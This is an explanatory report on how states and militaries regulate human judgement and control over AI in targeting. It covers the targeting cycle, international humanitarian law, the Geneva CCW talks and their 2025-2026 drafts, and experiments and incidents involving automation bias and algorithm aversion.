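# Rules and guidance on the human role in military decisions that use AI

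## The human role in military decisions and who makes rules about it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, to find and rank possible targets and, in some weapons, to strike them. The human role is what people decide, know, supervise and answer for when a military uses AI. The states that discuss the subject at the United Nations agree that people must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons. They disagree about how much those people must know and control, and about whether existing law is enough or a new treaty is needed.

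An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The UN talks use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Such a weapon may use AI but doesn't have to, and some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets and actions to people but does not itself apply force. Its uses go well beyond attacks and include decisions about whom to detain and for how long, according to a report published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

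Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by their role in human decisions. An autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people made earlier and in general terms, for instance by specifying a type of target. A decision-support system informs a particular decision that a person has yet to make. A weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter therefore attacks unless something stops it, while the same mistake by decision-support software leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

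### One pass through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from setting aims and finding targets to approving, carrying out and assessing an attack. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases, while Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into a four-phase version. In real operations the phases overlap and repeat, but the six-phase version is easy to follow with an example. Suppose a NATO-led force wants to cut off an enemy's supply of artillery shells, and one of the enemy's depots is at the edge of a town.

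In the first phase, the commander sets objectives and issues guidance within target categories approved by the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body. People do nearly all of this work. Blanchard and Bruun think serious AI support at this level is probably still mostly a hope, although wargaming software may indirectly influence the objectives.

Target development comes next. Intelligence staff study the supply network, find the depot and record where it is and what it does. The commander, or a staff branch acting for the commander, then chairs a board that checks whether the depot is a lawful target and serves the objectives. If the depot passes, the board puts it on a target list. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes decision-support systems that combine satellite images, drone footage and intercepted signals, and pick out patterns faster than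 analysts can. At this stage, such a system could propose the depot as a target. It could also propose the people who run the depot, by comparing their daily movements with those of other suspects. The board still decides, but the software has influenced which candidates the board considers.

Staff then work out which weapon the force could use and estimate the harm to the town. Software can make that estimate or recommend a munition. One US company has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. Its training data reportedly includes military doctrine and the law of armed conflict.

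The doctrine places the commander's decision in the fourth phase, when the commander gives final approval to a prioritised list of targets. The approved list serves as a formal order to engage them. If staff cannot mitigate the harm to civilians, they brief the commander on the options, and the commander approves or cancels the attack. Software has no authority at this point, but much of what the commander reads may be software output from the previous two phases.

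A unit then plans the mission and carries it out. It must call off the attack if the depot turns out to be something else, or if the harm to civilians now looks excessive. Decision-support systems can help track a target. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. An autonomous weapon can act only in this phase. Someone launches it, its sensors compare what they detect with a stored target profile, and it strikes if the two match.

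*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) sets out the usual terms for a person's role in the use of force. A human in the loop has to authorise the use of force. A human on the loop supervises a weapon that can fire by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. With the human off the loop, the weapon finds and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight. Bode warns that adding a person at the end of the process may create only the appearance of control.

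In the last phase, staff assess the damage, including civilian casualties, and recommend whether to strike again. Software can also help estimate the damage.

In what NATO calls dynamic targeting, staff deal with targets that turn up during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, and check and rank them in whatever time is left. The commander can also delegate the authority to approve an engagement, so one officer on shift may decide on a target that a board might otherwise have studied at length.

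The line between the two kinds of system is not fixed. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun also discuss Habsora ("Gospel"), which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets. People formally authorise the strikes, but the process reportedly leaves so little friction between recommendation and attack that, without well-designed procedures, the targeting decision could become automatic in practice.

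### What the law of armed conflict already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs every attack in an armed conflict, with or without AI. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Its rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

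At the depot, distinction depends on whether the building really holds shells. Proportionality requires someone to weigh dead and injured townspeople against a shortage of shells at the front, though the two can't be measured in a common unit. Precautions might mean waiting until night, when the road outside is empty.

These duties fall on people and states, not machines. Under NATO's doctrine, commanders are responsible for targeting, and legal advisers support them. Those who carry out an attack must also apply the law, based on the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained. Governments are responsible as well. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that one of the few points settled in the UN talks is that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine.

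Before any fighting, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires parties to check whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This legal review clearly covers autonomous weapons, but according to Blanchard and Bruun, it is less certain whether it covers decision-support software. The ICRC has argued that states should review such software where it forms part of a weapon platform or influences how a force uses its weapons. States have not yet examined the question systematically.

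These rules set a standard of conduct whose application depends on the circumstances. None of them specifies how much time a person needs, which facts that person must have or what rank may approve an attack. NATO's doctrine defines "feasible" as what is practicable at the time, with the information reasonably available. A board with three weeks and a gun crew with thirty seconds can both meet that standard. Proportionality is just as open, because the test is what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not what happened afterwards. The plan for each operation determines who may approve which attacks.

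NATO allies disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is military. Under NATO doctrine, an attacker in doubt should presume that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that adopting one might demand more certainty than combat allows.

This flexibility is justified because a fixed minimum of time would be absurd for a ship under missile attack. But a force that buys AI software that produces targets faster than its staff can check them has chosen to shorten the available time, and the word "feasible" does not settle whether the force may then use the lack of time as an excuse. Armed forces can set themselves tighter limits. NATO's targeting guidance, for example, is allowed to be stricter than IHL but never looser, and guidance on the human role can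 have much of its effect by setting such stricter limits.

### Competing phrases for the human role

The law does not specify how much human involvement is required, so states have spent years arguing over how to describe it. Many states and campaign groups prefer "meaningful human control", the older and more demanding wording. Bruun and colleagues cite a 2023 draft protocol from 14 parties to the talks, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, as an example of the view that international humanitarian law (IHL) requires such control. They read the phrase as implying that a person makes constant, analytical decisions.

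The American phrase "appropriate human judgement" comes from the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive, first issued in 2012, refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording allows for a weapon that nobody steers from moment to moment, provided that people have thought properly about where and how to use it.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the UN talks, introduced the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" into the states' joint draft, and most states endorsed it in 2025. The phrase covers both what a person weighs up (judgement) and whether that person can direct or limit what the weapon does (control). "Context-appropriate" suits states that think the necessary human involvement depends on the situation, a position that 11 European countries set out in a 2025 paper. India and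 Israel had reservations. One worry was whether the phrase would apply to design, deployment and use alike.

The terms human judgement and control have broad support, but there is no agreement on their legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that IHL already implicitly requires both. The United States regards them as useful guidance on how to comply with IHL, not as existing legal requirements. A force that lets control lapse is therefore breaking the law today under the first view, while under the US view it has departed from good practice and may or may not have broken any rule.

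Bode prefers the term "human agency" to "control" because "control" tends to draw attention to the last moments before a strike and away from earlier choices, such as how people prepare the data.

### Two ways of making rules

Governments can negotiate a text with each other and then apply it at home. This top-down route may produce a treaty, which binds the states that join it, or a political commitment, which is a public promise that creates no legal obligation.

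Rules can also come from existing practice. People who design, buy and use military systems already decide what an operator sees on the screen, how long the operator has to respond and who signs off. Rule-makers can collect and compare these practices, then turn the better ones into a manual, a technical standard or a military directive. Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that such practices shape what states consider acceptable even when nobody writes them down.

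Member states approved NATO's targeting doctrine, but much of it describes how targeting staffs work. It opens with reservations from Belgium, Germany and the United States. A member can record its objection to a paragraph and the document still takes effect, whereas in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, one objection can stop the whole text.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

Those talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that opened for signature in 1981. It restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, so the parties can respond to a new weapon by adding a protocol. According to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the treaty has 128 parties. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts open to all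 parties has led the work on autonomous weapons. Its task for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

The CCW decides by consensus: a proposal passes only if no party objects. However large the majority, it cannot outvote a single determined opponent. The advantage is that any text which does get through has at least the acquiescence of the major military powers among the parties. The cost is that few texts get through. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A protocol of 2003 deals with explosives left behind after fighting.)

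By the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, more than 100 states had pushed for new law. Løvold recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the parties settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

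The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt resolutions by vote. In December 2025 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against the resolution and could not block it, but it does not bind them.

### What the Geneva talks leave out

The Group's mandate covers technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", which excludes software that only advises. Yet ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes AI decision support as fully integrated into current armed conflicts, mostly before force is used, in planning, targeting and the evaluation of attacks. In the depot example, the Group's talks mainly concern the fifth phase, when an autonomous weapon might strike. They hardly address the earlier phases, in which software might have proposed the depot as a target and estimated the harm to the town.

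Scholarship, too, has paid less attention to decision support than to autonomous weapons, as Dorsey and Bo (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Dorsey attributes this partly to an assumption that the software is harmless because a person checks its output and can correct any error.

When Blanchard and Bruun wrote in mid-2025, no multilateral forum was devoted to decision support. The UN has since opened a wider but modest discussion of military AI. When the Secretary-General asked for views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, 31 member states replied, compared with 73 states that answered a similar request on autonomous weapons a year earlier. The General Assembly then scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 for states to share perspectives, not to draft rules.

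Blanchard and Bruun see three options: bring decision-support software into the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or leave it to general discussions of military AI. Participants in the existing talks have a decade of expertise on people working with machines, but the range of decision-support software could overload the agenda. General discussions would probably yield little detail on the specific risks. A separate process would take time to set up, and it could produce conflicting rules for a system like the Patriot, whose operators can change the human role by switching the system's mode.

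## How people perform when AI advises or acts in targeting

A rule that a person must approve every attack protects civilians only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Guidance on the human role therefore depends on how well people judge a machine's advice about targets, and researchers have begun to test this.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and algorithm aversion is their tendency to reject it even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. In the example of the ammunition depot at the edge of a town, an officer with automation bias might approve a strike on a building that the software had misidentified as the depot. An officer with algorithm aversion might dismiss a correct alert that a family had moved in next door.

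### Experiments with members of the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The instructions sometimes described the adviser as extensively tested and sometimes as still in training.

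Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who had got every practice question right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who had got none right.

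A switch is not necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. These figures therefore measure how much people rely on advice but don't show how often it misleads them.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closer to measuring misplaced trust. Their participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians on uncertain visual evidence, with a robot giving its opinion. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random and its opinion carried no information about the target. Making the robot look more human increased their trust only modestly.

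### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Members of the public don't choose targets, and soldiers may behave differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%. (The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.)

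The cadets also responded sensibly to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

Kahn and colleagues also classify about 44% of the cadets' rounds, and 45% of the public's, as rejections of correct advice. Both figures are probably too high. With five easier rounds per cadet and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 516. Their count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had nothing to reject.

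It is unclear why the cadets did better than the public. West Point teaches cadets about AI, but it also selects them, and they took the test three years after the public did. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, although the gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. The researchers say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

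*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger military study, found a different pattern. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where the expected harm to civilians was high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, but that this difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

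This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But the comparison measured willingness to approve, and someone who distrusts software in general can still miss a particular error. The extra detail also made people more willing to approve strikes, which helps only if the recommendations are sound.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 test of 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each trainee acted as the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips had correct labels imitating AI object recognition, some had incorrect labels, and others had none. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.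 What the person was carrying did affect them. In one set of clips, trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly about someone holding a camera than about someone holding a rifle.

The study had only 81 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants had also been warned in the instructions that the labels might be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suspect that people preferred to rely on what they could see themselves.

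That last explanation may help reconcile the results. The Australian trainees could see the person on the screen, whereas the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments were unsure what they had seen and deferred to the robot. If so, the danger is greatest when the person approving a target has little information besides the software's output. A targeting board looking at a list of coordinates may be in that position.

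*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems with varying features. The officers placed more trust in systems with non-lethal purposes, higher precision, some human control and international oversight. This contradicts the view that officers defer uncritically to machines, but the survey measured stated attitudes, not performance.

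### Evidence from operations

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because established practice favoured the automated settings. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of the accident involving a Royal Air Force Tornado.

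The opposite failure, rejecting a system's correct output, has killed far more people in a single incident. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

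Evidence about Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly identifies suspected militants in Gaza, is much weaker. GRIP's *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) reports that Lavender helped list 37,000 people as potential targets in the first weeks of the war. The best-known account is an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described checks of about 20 seconds per target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, and said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

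Citing later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds for review was likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had decided to accept. The Israeli military has not published review times or error rates that would settle the matter.

The disagreement matters to anyone drafting rules because the two explanations call for different remedies. Better training might help if officers approved bad recommendations because they trusted the machine too much. But if commanders had accepted a 10% error rate as policy, an officer who approved targets quickly was doing what the organisation wanted, and training about automation bias would not change that.

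The 2026 war against Iran involved AI-assisted targeting on a larger scale. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. According to press reports cited by Kahn and colleagues, Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, points to reports that forces also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven. None of the experiments above tested a language model.

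On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported that the US strike killed 157 people and that there were grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. In September, The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) noted that the US military had not yet officially acknowledged responsibility.

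Much less is certain about the part AI played. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, it attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays these findings, but its headline goes well beyond them because AI was one of several factors. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

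The error seems to have had a mundane cause, an outdated intelligence record. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the site had changed and the military had not updated its record. An old record can mislead a human analyst as easily as a computer. The public evidence can't yet show whether a slower process would have led someone to look at a newer picture.

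### How human judgement weakens

Time pressure is the most obvious limit on how well an officer can check an AI recommendation. An officer with minutes can look for contradicting evidence, such as a recent image or a second source, but one with only seconds can do little more than decide whether the recommendation looks plausible. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of time.

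The volume of recommendations creates a problem even when each one is sound. Shereshevsky illustrates this by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back, partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. More targets remove that practical limit. Shereshevsky worries that a force could then cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. He presents this as theory and leaves open whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would show more restraint without the software.

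Volume also makes checking harder. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft argues that people cannot verify enough targets to support 1,000 strikes. It also argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target isn't verifying anything, because even developers can't reconstruct how such a model reached a particular output. The second claim goes too far, because an officer can see a playground in a recent photograph without tracing the model's calculations. A fairer question is whether the officer has such a photograph for each of several hundred targets, and the time to look at it.

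Uncertainty is often hidden from the person who has to decide. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes "brittleness", a rapid loss of performance when a system meets conditions unlike its training data. For example, a model trained on vehicles in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. Performance can also drift after a force starts using a system, and operators may not be able to tell.

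Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who have seen a system get 200 targets right have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The Israeli results suggest that on-screen explanations might help, but Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

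Loss of skill would take longer to appear. Dobos and colleagues set out the argument that ethical judgement needs practice, and that officers who regularly leave hard decisions to software may do worse when it is unavailable or wrong. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this loss "moral deskilling". The direct evidence comes from outside the military. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away, and extended the bias to ambiguous cases. People can therefore learn a machine's mistakes within a single experiment, but nobody seems to have measured whether years of using decision-support software erode an officer's judgement.

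Responsibility can also become so widely shared that nobody feels it strongly. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people protect themselves from guilt by treating a decision as partly the machine's, or as belonging to the commanders who authorised its use. In the reported history of the Minab strike, the people involved included those who kept the site record, those who cut the staff, those who built and configured the software, and whoever approved the target. Each could reasonably have expected someone else to catch the error. A rule that focuses on the person who approved the target may not address the earlier failures.

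### The case that AI improves targeting

People make terrible targeting errors without AI. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul on a car thought to be carrying a bomb killed ten civilians, seven of them children. *Above the law* (2023) cites a military investigation that suggested staff had misinterpreted the intelligence, including eight hours of drone footage. Supporters of AI in targeting can fairly ask whether software would have done worse.

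They can also point to specific ways it might do better. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that detects civilians near a target, including passersby an analyst might miss. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each detection before it enters the check for civilian harm. Unlike a system such as Lavender, which adds targets, this software gives officers reasons not to strike. Central Command seems to see value in such checks, since it responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence.

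*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues more broadly that much of the ethical anxiety about military AI is misplaced, because artillery, strategic bombing and long-range precision weapons had already distanced those who use force from those who suffer it. AI does continue that trend, but decision-support software also suggests what to fire at, which a long-range gun doesn't do.

The available figures are stronger evidence that AI lets forces target faster and with fewer people than that it makes targeting more accurate. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That saving in labour is little evidence about civilian deaths. A force could use the people it saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets, and Maven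 reportedly helped US forces strike thousands of targets in Iran.

The experiments offer the optimists some support. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants who had done badly during practice, those who knew more about AI used its advice better. The share of their changed answers that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, rose with knowledge of AI from about 50% to nearly 70%. But correct labels did not measurably help the Australian trainees. A proper test would compare errors on the same set of targets with and without the software, and would count wrongly approved strikes and missed civilians separately. No public study from a real conflict does this, so the claim that AI protects civilians in practice remains plausible but unproven.

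### What a rule can infer

None of these findings gives drafters a number to put in a rule. The West Point estimate of 8% comes from volunteers who classified ten aircraft each for a little course credit. It can't be used to predict the error rate of an officer near the end of a night shift, let alone a board with three weeks to study a depot. The reported 20 seconds in Gaza, even if accurate, doesn't show how much time would have been enough.

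People writing rules also can't assume that soldiers trust machines too much. The May 2025 draft from the Geneva talks sensibly calls for states to take measures against automation bias, but the Israeli experiment and the Vincennes case suggest that excessive distrust deserves attention too. Officers who learn only to be suspicious of software may ignore it when it correctly warns them that civilians are present.

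The evidence justifies some scepticism about approval as a safeguard. A signature doesn't show that the person with the authority to stop an attack had the time or the independent information to recognise a mistake. Rule-makers can therefore reasonably ask what the approver could see apart from the system's recommendation. They can also ask a force to test its own personnel on the system they will use, at the pace they will have to work, because results from one task have transferred poorly to another. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) includes training among its remedies, and the West Point results are encouraging on that point, but training can't correct an outdated map or an error rate that commanders have chosen to accept.

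## What states have drafted on human judgement and control

Diplomats in Geneva spent three years trying to agree on what people must be able to decide and control when a force uses an autonomous weapon. The Group of Governmental Experts adopted the resulting elements text by consensus in September 2026. The United States, Russia and China did not block it.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the Group provisionally agreed on a definition in November 2024. Revised drafts of the text followed in May and December 2025. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists six later documents, including a draft report of 7 July 2026, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. On the evening of Friday 4 September, the Chair proposed that delegates "stop the clock", according to an automatic UN transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations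 Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next morning.

### The measures in the December 2025 text

The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says, in its central sentence on the human role, that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that an autonomous weapon's use and effects comply with international law, and with IHL in particular. It then lists five measures that states should take to provide this judgement and control, and allows for others.

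To see what the measures involve, suppose the force in the earlier example launches an autonomous munition to find and attack trucks carrying shells away from the depot, instead of bombing the depot itself.

The first measure places the weapon under a responsible chain of command and has a human assess the legal obligations, especially as they apply to the effects of the weapon's targeting functions. It also includes due regard for ethical considerations. Before the launch, the commander would have to consider whether the munition can distinguish an army truck from a delivery van, and what would happen if it struck one in the high street. But the measure does not require anyone to look at each truck before the munition hits it, so a single assessment for the whole mission could be enough.

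Under the draft, states should also ensure that the people responsible for the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They can do this by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of the mission, and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself. The commander might confine the munition to one model of truck, a single road, forty minutes and two strikes. Each limit keeps the situation close to the one the commander assessed, since a road that is empty at six in the morning may be full of schoolchildren at eight. The draft gives no figures, so each state judges for itself whether a limit of forty minutes or four days is tight enough for people to anticipate the weapon's effects.

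A third measure prevents the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. If the munition found no trucks on the road, for example, it could not start searching the next valley on its own. The draft still allows small changes and does not define "significantly".

Under the measure on deactivation, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A state could therefore rely on a self-destruct timer and build no means of recalling the weapon. There is a practical reason to allow this, because jamming can cut the link to a weapon in flight. But a timer only limits how long the weapon stays active. If the commander learned ten minutes after launch that refugees had entered the target area, nobody could stop the attack.

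The last measure limits the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes this as a restriction to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A barn where soldiers store shells is a military objective only because of that use, and it becomes a civilian building again once they remove the shells. A weapon with a stored target profile could easily miss that change. Read literally, the word "objects" would also have ruled out attacks on people.

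Under the draft, states should also provide interfaces that operators can understand, written guidance, and training in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do. They should test the weapon's capabilities and effects, including through realistic simulations, and take measures against automation bias "as much as possible". These provisions address several of the weaknesses that experiments have found, but only in general terms. No provision calls for a force to measure how often its own operators catch the weapon's errors, or specifies how much time or independent information an operator needs.

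### "Must", "should" and "is needed"

Delegates argued over verbs as well as substance, because "must" and "shall" express a duty while "should" expresses a recommendation. The December draft uses "should" for all five measures and for the provisions on interfaces, testing, training and automation bias. It uses "must" mainly for duties that states already have, such as ensuring individual accountability and suppressing violations of IHL.

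The central sentence uses "is needed" instead of either verb. This wording presents human judgement and control as a condition of obeying the law, without declaring that a state breaks the law by failing to provide them. States that think IHL already requires both can read the sentence as a duty, while the United States can read it as advice.

Under the December draft, states "must" take its prohibitions and measures into account when they design, develop and use autonomous weapons. States would therefore have had to consider the measures, even though these were only recommendations. That would have given engineers a reason to build in a time limit or an off switch before any commander asked for one.

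In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised the words "in addition to their legal obligations", which introduced the measures on a weapon's life cycle. Those measures include legal reviews, which are already compulsory for parties to Additional Protocol I, so the phrase made a legal duty look optional.

In the last week of the talks, states were still arguing over verbs, which the Chair called "something of a headache" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). On 2 September, Russia objected to "it is prohibited" in a paragraph on attacks against civilians and suggested "must not". The next day, India wanted verbs that would not prejudge the nature of the instrument, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September.

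The December draft included a clause saying that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations, so on 3 September he deleted the whole clause, according to the United Nations transcript for that morning. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted leaving the matter to later negotiations.

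The wording on legal reviews moved in the other direction. In December, the text said states "should" conduct them. By the evening of 4 September, Türkiye was listing the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must". The change is smaller than it looks, because Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that each state would carry out reviews only in line with its own obligations.

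### What changed by September

Three accounts from people in the room show most of what happened to the final text. Human Rights Watch listed the main deletions. Türkiye recorded its reading of the paragraphs a few hours before adoption. The Chair presented the finished report the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These accounts show which ideas survived more reliably than they show the exact wording, so a provision that nobody reported as lost may still have changed.

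| Provision in the December 2025 draft | Verb in December | Reported position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | is needed | Kept; the Chair calls it a requirement |
| Human assessment of legal obligations | should | Lost the reference to ethics |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | should | No reported deletion |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | should | Kept in some form |
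| Deactivation or self-destruction | should | No reported deletion |
| Defined perimeter and military objects | should | Lost the limit to military objects by July |
| Taking the provisions into account in design, development and use | must | Lost the references to design and development |
| No manufacture or transfer of unlawful systems | shall | Gone since 3 September |
| Legal reviews | should | Now "must" |
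| Understanding of a weapon's capabilities and limitations | should | Weaker: "can be understood" |
| Interfaces, guidance and training for users | should | No reported deletion |
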